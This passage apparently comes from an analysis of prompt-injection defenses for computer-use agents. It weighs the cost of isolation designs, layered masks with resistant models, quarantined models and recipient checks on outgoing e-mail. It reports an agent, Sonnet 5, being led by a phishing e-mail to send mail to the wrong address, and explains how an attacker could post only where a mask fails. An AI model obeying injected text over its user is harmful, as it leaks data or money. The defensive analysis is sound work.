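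Whether isolation is worthwhile depends heavily on how often the model follows injections, as a rough calculation shows. For every three ordinary tasks, SA-CUA completed about one fewer than an unprotected agent. Suppose a completed task is worth $1 to the user and one task in 1,000 contains an injection. Isolation then costs about 33 cents per task. If the unprotected model follows 0.1% of injections, there is one hijacking per million tasks, and isolation pays for itself only if the average hijacking costs more than about $330,000. If the model follows 3.1% of them, the break-even cost is about $11,000.

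By this measure, isolation is hard to justify when a resistant model is buying coffee filters, but much easier to justify when an agent can empty a company's bank account or send out its customers' records. The calculation also holds the frequency of attacks fixed, although attackers would presumably try more often if agents controlled more money.

### Using both

A developer can use a resistant model as the planner behind a mask. The mask keeps out most injections, and the model's training helps if the mask misses one. If the mask leaves an injection visible on 2% of pages and the model follows 2% of the injections it sees, 0.04% of injections succeed. The mask fails because of a wrong label and the model because of persuasive text, so the two failures are less likely to coincide than the mistakes of two models reading the same page. An attacker who learns where the mask misses injections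 could still post only there, which would raise the success rate back to 2%.

A resistant model could also serve as the quarantined model. In CaMeL-NOVA, the quarantined model reads the attacker's text and supplies the plan's click locations, so the remaining attacks occur there. A company that runs a small open model on its own computers could train it with a method like ERASE. This should help against injected instructions to return a particular answer, but probably less against fake buttons or false prices.

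A third option is to leave the agent's view of the screen unchanged and restrict only the actions that could do serious harm. Both of Sonnet 5's errors ended with an e-mail to an address that was not the colleague's. Software could have compared the address with the user's contacts before the e-mail was sent, without reading the phishing e-mail. This check would work the same way however many times an attacker tried.
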